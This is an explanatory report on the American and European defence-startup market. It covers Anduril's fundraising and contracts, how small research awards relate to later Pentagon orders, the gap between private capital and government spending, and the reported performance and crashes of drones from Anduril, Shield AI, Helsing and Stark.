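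During Anduril's early fundraising, Fubini tried to interest other investors in the company. Some of the best of them called former senior defence officials, as careful investors do. He says the officials repeatedly told them "this will never work". Fubini thinks the officials' experience misled them, because they had seen so many attempts to get new products through the purchasing system fail. He and Sanders recall that it took about three years before the company was clearly succeeding.

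Fubini told this story as a successful early investor, when Anduril was already famous. General Catalyst, another early shareholder, also recalls a consensus against defence in 2017. Stephens calls the Anduril of that year "the pariah of Silicon Valley" in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory, & Peter Thiel*. All three have reason to remember strong opposition, because it makes their judgement look better.

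Few investors were paying attention to defence startups, but those who were supplied Anduril with plenty of money. The company was worth more than $1 billion by 2019, and by January 2020 it had raised over $200 million from its first backers and several others, including Andreessen Horowitz, 8VC and Spark Capital. Fubini rejects the idea that Anduril relied on unusually patient or ideological investors. He told Asplund that cheques of that size were common in other fields, and that Anduril met ordinary venture criteria because it had a giant market and a team that could reach it.

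Not all former officials were hostile either, at least later on. Elad Gil spoke to former officials and officers before leading a funding round in Anduril in about 2021, and he writes in *Anduril & Defense Tech* that all of them thought the company an important part of the change the military needed. But Anduril had customers by then, which Fubini's contacts could not have known in 2017, and Gil published only a selection of the interviews, in a post announcing his investment.

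Accounts from investors who turned down Palantir or Anduril are hard to find. Sequoia Capital and other leading firms declined Palantir in 2004, according to Briefly's *From CIA cash to local police*, a summary of a Fast Company article. The well-known account of Sequoia's Michael Moritz doodling through most of the meeting comes from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Karp's resentment is well documented, but there is little record of why Sequoia declined. One firm that turned Palantir down suggested that it approach In-Q-Tel, so that firm thought the company had a future with a different kind of investor.

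Interviews from before Anduril existed are better evidence because hindsight cannot have shaped them. *There's no app for that* (Tama, 2015), a study for the Brookings Institution, includes 22 interviews with technology executives and venture investors. Clint Chao of Moment Ventures said he was unlikely to fund a company whose first target was a federal customer, because the sales took too long. John Balen of Canaan Partners said, "You can't build a company on this kind of business." He described a company in his portfolio that had kept one person in Washington full time and won some deals after three years.

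Ninety percent of the executives in the study had no personal or ideological objection to national security work, and about 70 percent named the purchasing process as the main barrier. Around half had bid for such work, and most of those had won some. Yet the majority did not want to pursue more. Entrepreneurs who had tried selling to the government were the least willing to try again, while those who had not were more hopeful. Tama found his interviewees through social media and his own contacts, so the percentages describe a small, unrepresentative group, but they fit the view that the objections were mainly commercial.

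### The 2022 forecasts

Five years after Anduril's founding, well-informed people still expected private investment in defence startups to run out. In December 2021 Boyle, by then at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that there were "at most, two years" before founders gave up and private capital disappeared. In early 2020 she had feared that if the existing defence startups failed, investors would avoid the Pentagon for 20 or 30 years.

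Pickett (2022), in *Reboot the Defense Innovation Ecosystem*, similarly predicted that the best venture firms would "soon" stop investing in the federal market because their bets were not paying off. Shands Pickett ran the government work of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems. His article appeared on 7 April 2022 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security.

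Pickett saw four possible outcomes for a defence startup. It could become another Palantir, which nobody had yet done. It could sell itself, usually for less than its investors wanted. It could return to civilian customers after its military trials brought no further work. Or it could survive as a "zombie", without enough money to grow, which he thought would happen to most. The Air Force's innovation office had awarded 1,436 pilot contracts in fiscal 2020, but Pickett argued that such pilots rarely led to production orders. He wanted the Pentagon to give startups at least ten large production contracts a year, similar to one Anduril had just won that was worth up to $1 billion.

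Rebecca Gevalt replied to Pickett on 3 May in *Fear Not the Demise of Venture Capital Funding for Defense* (2022). She was a partner at Dcode Capital, a fund that invests in companies selling to the government. She thought Pickett put too much weight on stock market listings, since SpaceX was worth over $100 billion and Anduril $4.6 billion without being listed. She thought most startups should not expect a programme of record, but could build a business by winning smaller contracts from the officials who control budgets, or by supplying part of a prime contractor's system.

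Gevalt reported that 18 of the 115 companies her firm, Dcode, had worked with were worth over $1 billion and did business with the government. But Dcode looks for companies that have already succeeded commercially, so their valuations are weak evidence of whether a startup can live on military orders. Both writers also had a commercial interest in the matter, and Pickett and Boyle were pressing the Pentagon to buy more. Warning that investors will leave helps people argue for larger contracts, whether or not the warning is accurate.

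By Crunchbase's narrow count, funding held roughly steady until 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025. The best-known firms also stayed. In January 2022, Andreessen Horowitz launched a practice for companies that support the national interest, and General Catalyst invested in every Anduril round from the first to the Series G in 2025. Pickett and Gevalt wrote within ten weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but neither predicted its effect on investors. Fubini considers the war the main reason that engineers and investors changed their minds.

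Pickett was more accurate about the Pentagon as a customer. Between 2021 and January 2024, when Boyle's two years had just run out, venture investors put more than $100 billion into American defence technology, evidently broadly defined. Yet the Pentagon was still hard to persuade, according to Somerville (2024) in *Investors Are Betting on Defense Startups. The Pentagon Isn't*. Pickett had expected investors to leave if large orders did not arrive, but they were willing to wait much longer than he expected.

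### Which objections were right

The prediction that a new defence company would "never work" was wrong, and so was the assumption that investors would value every defence company at two times revenue. Anduril had revenue of just over $2 billion in 2025 and was valued at $61 billion in May 2026, about 30 times that revenue. At two times revenue, it would have been worth a little over $4 billion, less than half of what the fund in the example needs. Stephens has doubts about whether such valuations will last. He told Lazarus (2026), in *Anduril's Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*, that established defence companies still trade at 2 to 2.5 times revenue and that the prices of most mid-stage startups are no longer realistic.

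The objections about slow sales, small markets and pilots that lead nowhere were correct for most companies but less useful for judging Anduril. Its founders had experience of selling to the government from Palantir, and they raised enough money to develop several products while they waited for orders. Venture funds depend on a few exceptional companies for their returns, so investors who were right about the typical startup could still make the wrong decision.

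Refusing to invest could still be reasonable. Suppose the fund in the example spends $25 million on its 15 percent stake, and the company either reaches $10 billion or becomes worthless. Success would return 60 times the investment. Over many such bets, the fund would break even if one company in 60 succeeded and triple its money if one in 20 did. On those terms, investing made sense for someone who put Anduril's chances at one in ten, but not for someone who put them at one in 100. Nobody in 2017 could show which estimate was better because Palantir and SpaceX were the only precedents, and Anduril's later success adds just one more.

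Anduril's backers do not expect many more companies like it. Fubini doubts that there is "another Anduril to build", although he still invests in defence companies with narrower aims. Sanders warns that a startup valued at 50 times its revenue when it raises money becomes too expensive for acquirers valued at only twice their own. Stephens expects "a couple of new credible players" and calls the rest "noise".

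## How a startup gets from a first contract to a lasting order

A startup that wants to supply the American military usually begins with a small research award or a prototype agreement. It then tries to get a unit to test the product, and hopes for a production contract and eventually a programme of record. Companies sometimes skip a step or take two at once. A different office usually controls the money at each step, so an official who likes the product at one step can rarely promise funding for the next.

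### The steps and who decides

The smallest contract on the way to a lasting order is a first-phase SBIR award. At the Air Force, three government specialists separately score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The highest-scoring proposals win, down to a cutoff that depends on the budget, and a lower price does not help. In the years that Howell and colleagues studied, a first-phase award paid about $50,000 for three months' work in the Air Force's open competitions, where firms propose their own ideas. In the conventional competitions, where the Air Force names the technology it wants, the award paid $150,000 for nine months. The company delivers a report at the end. A second-phase award of $300,000 to $2 million then pays for a prototype over one or two years.

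Delays at this stage can seriously damage a small company. Bresler told Congress that her firm waited almost a year for a follow-on second-phase award because a contracting officer had entered a fixed-price contract as a cost-plus one. Other companies stay in the programme by choice. Critics call them "SBIR mills", firms that live on one research award after another and have little interest in selling a product.

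A prototype agreement can be much larger. The Pentagon often uses an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. A programme office or the Defense Innovation Unit chooses the company and negotiates the terms. The Navy recently used one to give CoAspire $70 million to develop a ground-launched cruise missile, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*, a newsletter on military purchasing. If companies competed for the prototype agreement, the military can buy the finished product without a second competition. But it still has to find the money, because the office that paid for the prototype may have no budget for production.

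Other transaction agreements are becoming more common. The *2025 NatSec100* (2025) is an annual list of 100 investor-backed companies from the Silicon Valley Defense Group, a non-profit that promotes links between startups and the Pentagon. Forty-three of the companies had used an other transaction agreement and 50 had received an SBIR award. Excluding SpaceX, about 12 percent of federal awards to these companies in fiscal 2024 were made outside the ordinary procurement rules, twice the share of the year before.

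The next step is a trial, in which troops use the product on a test range or on operations. A senior officer can sometimes pay for one without waiting for a new budget. Ross Fubini, the early Anduril investor, gave Asplund the example of an autonomous helicopter. Nobody at Anduril knew what it was for, he said, but a three-star general would agree to spend $2 million on it. Only some of the company's products, including its surveillance towers and anti-drone systems, went from trials to sales in the hundreds or thousands.

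Many companies run out of money in the "valley of death" between a good trial and a lasting order. Others win so many small contracts, each with its own demands, that they turn into custom engineering firms. Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, ended 17 older contracts in 2022 to concentrate on products. The Army favours small, frequent purchases, so drone makers have to guess how much to produce, according to a Defense One article summarised by the Naval Postgraduate School.

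To win a production contract, a startup needs a programme office that wants the product, has money Congress has approved for buying it, and can get a contracting officer to sign. The office can order under a prototype agreement, buy a finished commercial product, or run a full competition. Software companies have another problem. Military commands mostly buy software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs, and the war with Iran drained those accounts in fiscal 2026, according to a commentary summarised in Defense Tech and Acquisition.

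To create a programme of record, a military service has to put the product in its long-term budget plan and Congress has to approve the budget line. This can take two years or more after a successful trial. The Silicon Valley Defense Group advises officials not to treat programme-of-record status as an end in itself, and to buy in other ways if those get products to the troops.

### Anduril's contracts

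Anduril started with contracts of about $200,000, according to Asplund. Scott Sanders, its twelfth employee, remembers three sales as turning points. The first was the sale of surveillance towers to the border agency, Anduril's first paying customer.

The second was a $12.5 million contract with the Marine Corps, which Sanders places just before Anduril's Series B funding round in 2019. The Marines bought without a competition, under the federal procurement rules for commercial products. Anduril already had a finished product, so the Marines did not need to set up a development programme. Sanders describes the purchase as relatively quick.

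The third, in early 2022, was a contract worth up to $1 billion to equip US Special Operations Command against drones. Anduril spent 18 months competing for it against established contractors, while a group of about 20 engineers took equipment to Iraq and Syria and tested it day and night. It was the company's first programme in the Pentagon's largest category. A startup without large cash reserves could hardly have kept up that effort for so long with no certainty of an order.

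In 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril as one of the two companies to stay in its uncrewed aircraft competition, over Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Howell and colleagues value the programme at $6 billion.

The largest headline figure came in March 2026, when the Army announced an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The agreement replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions. Fortune (2026) presented it as a sign that the Pentagon was moving from small pilot projects to large commitments to a few startups.

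### Why a ceiling is not an obligation

The U.S. Army (2026) called the $20 billion value of its agreement with Anduril "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The agreement sets prices and discounts for Anduril's products in advance, and the government commits money only when it places an order. Anduril's president, Matt Steckman, described it as "an ordering guide" that any federal buyer could use, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). The first order, placed within days, was worth $87 million, less than 0.5% of the maximum. It made Lattice the common command software for the government's defences against drones.

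The ceiling only limits how much officials can order before they need a new contract, and the Army can let the agreement lapse after the first five years. The Army expects the pre-agreed terms to save weeks of negotiation. It has also promised that the agreement will not replace competition on future programmes.

Spread evenly over ten years, $20 billion would be $2 billion a year, about as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025. Some of that would be existing business, because the agreement absorbed the company's existing contracts. The special operations contract is another reason for caution about ceilings. Howell and colleagues count at least $756 million in contracts for Anduril from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command combined through 2023, which is less than the ceiling of the special operations contract alone.

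### The SpaceX and Palantir lawsuits

A startup can win a large order only if the military lets it compete. SpaceX and Palantir both went to court over this in the mid-2010s, and Sanders doubts that Anduril would exist if those two companies had not forced the military to let them compete.

SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for ordering 36 rocket cores without a competition from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX argued that it could launch some of the satellites for much less. They settled in January 2015, before the court ruled on the main question, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. The following year, SpaceX won a contract to launch a GPS satellite.

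In 2016, Palantir sued over the Army's plan to pay a contractor to develop a new version of the software its intelligence analysts use to combine and search data. Palantir said that it already sold a suitable product and that the Army had never properly considered buying it. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in October 2016, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018.

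The ruling required the Army to find out whether a commercial product would meet its needs before it paid to develop a new one, but it didn't require the Army to choose Palantir. Palantir and Raytheon then competed for the work, and in 2019, almost three years after it sued, Palantir won a contract with a ceiling of more than $800 million.

The cases opened particular markets but had little effect on Pentagon purchasing as a whole. Commercial products made up 16 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending in 2016 and about 19 percent in 2025, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*. Madeline Hart, who wrote it, works for Palantir.

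### Do small research awards lead anywhere?

Howell and colleagues published the best evidence on this question in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. From 2018 the Air Force ran open and conventional SBIR competitions side by side, with the same scoring system and sometimes the same evaluators. The researchers obtained the scores of both winning and losing firms, which the Air Force never makes public.

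Economists can estimate the effect of an award by comparing firms that just won with firms that just lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with. Firms close to the cutoff should be very similar, since the size of the budget determined where it fell and no single evaluator could easily push a favourite across it. If the firms just above the cutoff do much better afterwards than those just below it, the award is the likely reason.

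The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers tracked them until January 2023. Their model included every applicant but gave more weight to those near the cutoff. The results were similar when they looked only at the two firms on either side of the cutoff in each competition.

Winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract outside the SBIR programme by 11.4 percentage points. The researchers got this figure by adding two estimates. A conventional award lowered the chance by an estimated 8.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and an open award did 20 points better than that. Only about one firm in six in the sample obtained such a contract, so the gain is large, but the margin of error is wide and the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

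Open awards also raised a firm's chance of later venture investment by about 12 percentage points and its chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, though they seem to have made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards.

The open competitions might have done better simply because they attracted different companies. Almost 10 percent of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 percent of conventional ones. Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology made little difference to the results. The researchers also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. Among these, an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points after the same adjustments, but the effect on venture investment was no longer statistically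 significant. The finding about contracts is therefore firmer than the one about investment. The results favour the Air Force's reform, and one of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, but the team has published its code for others to check.

According to the researchers, a $50,000 award can matter to a company seeking millions because it lets the winner show investors that a military customer is interested. They give the example of Aevum, a rocket company that won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later. The interval is so short that Aevum may well have been on course for the contract anyway, so the statistical comparison is better evidence.

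Sanders has a much lower opinion of SBIR awards. He told Asplund that the odds of scaling one "are like the odds of becoming an astronaut". His view is compatible with the study's main result, which counts any later defence contract, whatever its size. Even if the full effect is added to the sample average, the chance of getting one is only about 28 percent. Sanders is talking about orders large enough to support a big company, which are far rarer. The researchers also found no effect from winning the much larger second-phase award. An open award can be a useful introduction to the military, but it is unlikely to lead to mass production.

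Anduril is a poor example for either side. Howell and colleagues present it as a product of the open programme and call an Air Force open award in 2019 its first contract with the US government, but Sanders remembers the border agency paying first. That agency is outside the Pentagon, so the claim could be true of the Pentagon, which the researchers were studying, but it is too broad as written. It is harder to say whether the Air Force award came before the Marine Corps sale, because both seem to date from around 2019 and Sanders admits that "time blurs".

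Whichever sale came first, Anduril did not depend on an award of about $50,000, because it had raised more than $200 million by January 2020. The Marine Corps awarded its contract, which Sanders considers far more important, under the rules for commercial products.

### Private capital and government orders

The NatSec100 lists are the most widely quoted measure of the gap between private investment in these companies and government orders from them. The 2026 figures below come from Defense Tech and Acquisition and from Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026).

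| | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Private capital raised to date | $70.1 billion | $118.2 billion |
| Federal contracts to date | $28.6 billion in awards | $16 billion in obligations |
| Most recent year | $4.1 billion from the Pentagon in 2024 | $4.3 billion from all agencies in fiscal 2025 |

On these figures, private capital was about two and a half times federal contracts on the 2025 list and more than seven times on the 2026 list. But the two lists cover different companies. SpaceX, which received more than half of the Pentagon's 2024 spending on the group, had apparently left the list by 2026, which probably explains why the lifetime total fell. The 2026 ranking was also the first to use government contract data directly, according to Pickard (2026) in *Where do great defense startups go?*. The growth in the ratio is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the gap has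 widened.

The gap is also partly due to how the list ranks companies. Companies scored higher in 2025 for raising capital and hiring staff, and many of those that had raised a lot have large civilian markets. Pickard notes that Databricks, whose data software is popular with businesses, and Whoop, which makes fitness bands, have appeared on every list. Investors did not back either company mainly in the hope of military orders.

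Some gap is normal, since a young company has to develop a product and build a factory before it can sell much. Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray argue in the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* that the military benefits from having investors carry "much of the early cost and risk". Not every company needs so much capital. Vannevar's president said in the 2025 NatSec100 report that the company had spent only $12 million of venture money since 2019 and had revenue of $80 million the previous year.

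The companies' share of Pentagon spending is a better measure of their progress. They received only 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract obligations in 2025, according to an estimate by Defense Tech and Acquisition quoted in Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in*. The Pentagon's total for fiscal 2025 was $521 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), so the estimate implies about $2.6 billion for the companies. This fits the $4.3 billion in the table if other agencies, such as NASA, supplied the rest.

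Other estimates, which cover different groups of companies, are also low. Brian Katz put startups' share at 1.3 percent. Contract money for the 15 most highly valued defence startups tripled between fiscal 2022 and 2025 but was still less than 1 percent of the total, according to another issue of Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*. A few companies at the top of the NatSec100 receive most of the group's money.

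By comparison, the Navy recently awarded submarine contracts worth $76.6 billion, and the Army raised the value of an agreement with Lockheed Martin for Patriot interceptors to $58.6 billion. Defense Tech and Acquisition points out that together these are worth 8.5 times as much as all the federal obligations the NatSec100 companies have ever received. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it sets the full value of long contracts against money already committed, and because the Army and Lockheed were still negotiating the final price. But even a small fraction of such a contract would be a very large order for a startup.

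The military has not been gaining suppliers of other kinds either. Bresler and Bresler (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, counted 67,797 Pentagon vendors in fiscal 2015 and 48,035 in fiscal 2024, although spending rose from $275 billion to $462 billion. The number of new vendors each year was flat at best, and they received very little of the money. The fall in the total is limited evidence of a loss of technology companies, because hotels were the most common type of vendor to leave. But about 6 percent of the departing companies did scientific and engineering research, the largest share of any industry in the government's classification.

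### Which reforms have changed orders

The government has introduced many purchasing reforms since early 2025, but few have visibly changed what it buys. Federal obligations to the NatSec100 companies rose by 22 percent in fiscal 2025, while the Pentagon's total rose by 9 percent. That fiscal year ended in September 2025, before Hegseth reorganised the buying offices or Congress passed the next defence law, so neither can explain the increase.

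Fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, is the first real test. The Pentagon releases its contract data after a delay of about 90 days, so the full figures were not yet available in early December.

Hart's analysis of the earlier years shows why the totals are hard to change. The five largest contractors have consistently received about a third of the money, and cost-plus contracts have accounted for about 30 percent. She estimates that only about a fifth of each year's spending goes to new purchases, while the rest continues existing programmes. To raise commercial products' share of total spending from 19 to 24 percent in one year, officials would have to raise those products' share of new purchases from 38.5 to 63 percent. Hart is not a neutral observer, because Palantir would benefit from such a shift. She acknowledges that the Pentagon's definition of "commercial" leaves out some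 products that companies developed with their own money.

An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to review planned purchases and justify those that were not commercial. Of the purchases they reviewed, 61 percent were not commercial, and approving officials rejected fewer than 1 percent of the requests to go ahead, so the order seems to have changed very little. A second order, in April 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default, but 95 percent of new spending already took that form in fiscal 2025. The defence law for fiscal 2026 has a stronger provision, section 1822, which Hart reads as requiring the defence secretary to approve every non-commercial purchase. If approvals are as easy to get as they were in 2025, the provision will also change little.

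Faster buying has not necessarily helped newcomers. In fiscal 2025, 7,294 companies received at least 90 percent of their Army, Navy or Air Force money without competition. Spending on these companies rose by 57 percent to $97 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026), which attributes the increase to the push for speed. Buying without competition can suit a startup, as the Marine Corps contract suited Anduril, but it also lets a busy official reorder from a familiar supplier.

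Some of the reforms make it easier to become a supplier, but they don't create orders. Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon suspended a requirement for outside audits of contractors' cybersecurity that was due to take effect in November, though companies still have to protect government data. The Defense Innovation Unit also plans a type of contract that would help startups get security clearances sooner, but in September it had not yet invited proposals (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

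Some officials think the Pentagon has relied too much on special routes for startups. According to a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026), Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the industrial base, argued in May 2026 that organisations such as the Defense Innovation Unit had brought in new companies without fixing the main purchasing system. McKinsey's *The state of US national security innovation* similarly reports stronger signals of demand but limited progress at scale.

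The Drone Dominance Program is the best example of a reform that has produced orders. Companies compete with working drones, and the Pentagon buys from the winners. After the first contest ended in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 small attack drones from 11 companies. It wanted half of them within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026), the companies had delivered 13,440 by 25 August and only three had completed their orders, mainly because of a shortage of parts.

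## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran showed about the products

War affects the market for defence startups by raising military budgets, using up weapons that governments then have to replace, and testing new products in public. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed European governments to spend record sums on rearmament. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has promised €10 billion for uncrewed systems alone.

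The most immediate effect of the war with Iran was to deplete weapons stocks. The war began on 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli air campaign, Operation Epic Fury. *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz* (Toropin, Anna and Finley, 2026) described it at the end of August as an intermittent war of more than six months. By June American forces had fired nearly half of their Patriot interceptors and about half of their THAAD interceptors, both of which shoot down incoming missiles, according to an analysis cited by DroneXL (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, put the pre-war Patriot stock at 2,200, according to The Washington Post's *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon's sweeping new strategy*.

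The Pentagon turned partly to startups to rebuild its stocks. Its most senior officials called Anduril, Shield AI, the cruise missile maker CoAspire and others to a meeting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Less than three weeks after its first combat use of LUCAS, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, the Pentagon also had plans to mass-produce it (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026)).

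Shortages bring orders to the companies that already make the missing weapons. iTiger's *US Defense Startups Still Play Supporting Role in Modern Warfare* argues that armies go to war with thoroughly tested equipment, and that the war mainly raised demand for products such as RTX's Tomahawk cruise missile. Anduril's uncrewed fighter was still a prototype.

### What cheap weapons cost

A LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, according to Fortune (2026), while an advanced missile can cost millions. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the LUCAS family. If a missile costs $2 million, an army could buy 57 drones at $35,000 each for the same money.

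A fair comparison must account for drones that miss. The German armed forces apparently expect their new attack drones to hit at least 25 percent of the time in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). Nobody has published a hit rate for LUCAS, so the table shows several possible rates.

| Chance that each drone hits | Average number of drones per hit | Drones needed for about a 90 percent chance of at least one hit | Cost of those drones |
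|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 22 | $770,000 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 8 | $280,000 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | $140,000 |
| 90 percent | 1.1 | 1 | $35,000 |

At the German figure of a 25 percent hit rate, the chance that eight drones all miss is about 10 percent (0.75 to the eighth power). Together, the eight drones cost a seventh as much as the missile.

A small drone carries less explosive than a cruise missile, so some targets need more than one hit. At a 25 percent hit rate, $2 million of drones should produce about 14 hits. If one missile can do as much damage as 14 drone hits, the drones have no price advantage. The calculation also assumes that each drone's chance of hitting is independent of the others'. If jamming defeats one drone's navigation, it may well defeat the others', and in that case sending more will not help.

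Shooting down a drone can cost far more than launching one. AllMind, a financial information service, puts the price of Iran's Shahed drone, which LUCAS copies, at $20,000 to $50,000. If an interceptor costs $2 million, a defender who fires one at each Shahed spends 40 to 100 times as much as the attacker. That can still be sensible if the drone is about to hit a power station. But the defender may run out of interceptors, and FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025) says that part of the problem is keeping enough of them for months of fighting.

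Cheap interceptors could help even if several of them miss. Suppose an interceptor drone costs $50,000 and stops a Shahed one time in four. The defender would spend an average of $200,000 for each Shahed it stopped, which is more than the attacker paid but a tenth of the price of a $2 million missile. It would also save its Patriots for ballistic missiles, which a small drone cannot stop.

Expensive drones did badly over Iran. The US Air Force lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers, which cost about $30 million each, according to DroneXL. The total, $720 million, would buy more than 20,000 LUCAS drones, though Reapers are reusable. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that drones replace some weapons and complement others. American forces used LUCAS alongside Tomahawk missiles in the opening strikes on Iran, and an official told Defense One (2026) that they fired "way more" than 21 Tomahawks.

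### Did the invasion of Ukraine start the boom?

The American evidence only partly supports Ross Fubini's view that the invasion of Ukraine was the main reason attitudes changed. Anduril and Shield AI started years earlier, and yearly funding had already jumped in 2021. Crunchbase's narrow count did not rise sharply again until 2025.

The invasion may still have supported defence funding, which might otherwise have fallen after 2021 with the rest of venture investment. But the invasion came in early 2022, so it cannot explain the earlier rise and at best partly explains the jump three years later.

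The evidence that the war in Ukraine changed investors' attitudes is stronger in Europe. According to Kyiv Post's summary of a Bloomberg article, most venture investors would not back European defence companies when Helsing started in 2021, but the war changed their minds. Stark, another German drone maker, followed in 2024. Yet European funding rose most steeply in 2026, and larger defence budgets and doubts about American protection probably contributed as much to that rise as the invasion did.

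There is little evidence on new companies. CSIS estimates that about 10,000 defence technology companies have entered the market since 2024, but showing whether the invasion of Ukraine made a difference would require a comparable count for the years before 2022. The Iran war came too late to explain the growth in 2025, though it may have added to the investment that followed.

### Anduril and Shield AI

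The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that drones matter, but much weaker evidence that American startups make good ones. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian companies made 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. That leaves about 40,000 from all foreign makers.

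Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers using them. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. It said an improved model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and showed that the company had dealt with the problems. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

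In January 2025 an Anduril Ghost drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Reuters verified a video of the crash, and Anduril said it had fixed the rotor fault that caused it. An Army spokesman said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril's Altius, a winged drone that can carry explosives, crashed in two Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, falling 8,000 feet in one of them. The evidence is better than for the Ghost's problems in Ukraine, because Reuters cites the Air Force's own summary. Anduril called the incidents it was asked about "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not find out how many others had failed, so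 outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

Claims that Anduril's Altius drones have succeeded in combat come mostly from those with a stake in them. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, according to two unnamed sources, and Palmer Luckey said in March 2025 that they had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Britain's defence ministry, which arranged a later £30 million contract, said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones. Neither Luckey nor the ministry said how many targets the drones had hit.

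Lattice, the software behind most of Anduril's products, has had trouble too. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running it shut down automatically because they had not followed instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that bad publicity was "what happens when you disrupt an industry" and that competitors had reason to knock the company down, but their motives have no bearing on whether the drones crashed.

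Shield AI's V-BAT is a drone that takes off and lands vertically. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, June 2026) cited two unnamed people who said that crashes in testing and training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet in 18 months. At about $1 million each, that would be a loss of more than $50 million. Shield AI did not comment on the count, but said that customers had reported only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. These figures cover different fleets and periods, so they cannot be combined into a crash rate.

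### Helsing and Stark

Helsing and Stark make loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area until an operator approves a target and then dive into it. A 2024 deal covered 4,000 of Helsing's first model, the HF-1, for Ukraine. About half had arrived by November 2025, and about 40 percent of those were still in storage, according to German defence ministry slides that Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post describes. Critics in Ukraine called the HF-1 expensive and ineffective, and the contract was changed to supply a newer model, the HX-2.

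Published results for the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus vary widely. The figures below come from Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises a Die Welt investigation; The Jerusalem Post, which summarises the Financial Times; Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*; and CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026).

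| Test | HX-2 | Virtus | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front | 5 hits in 14 attempts | – | Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry |
| German army trial, autumn 2025 | 5 hits, attempts not given | No hits in 2 attempts | People who spoke to the Financial Times |
| British exercise in Kenya, October 2025 | 17 hits, attempts not given | No hits in 2 attempts | People who spoke to the Financial Times |
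| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits in 17 flights | – | Press reports, confirmed by Helsing |
| German live-fire tests, November 2026 | Passed, no figures | Passed, no figures | German armed forces' press office |

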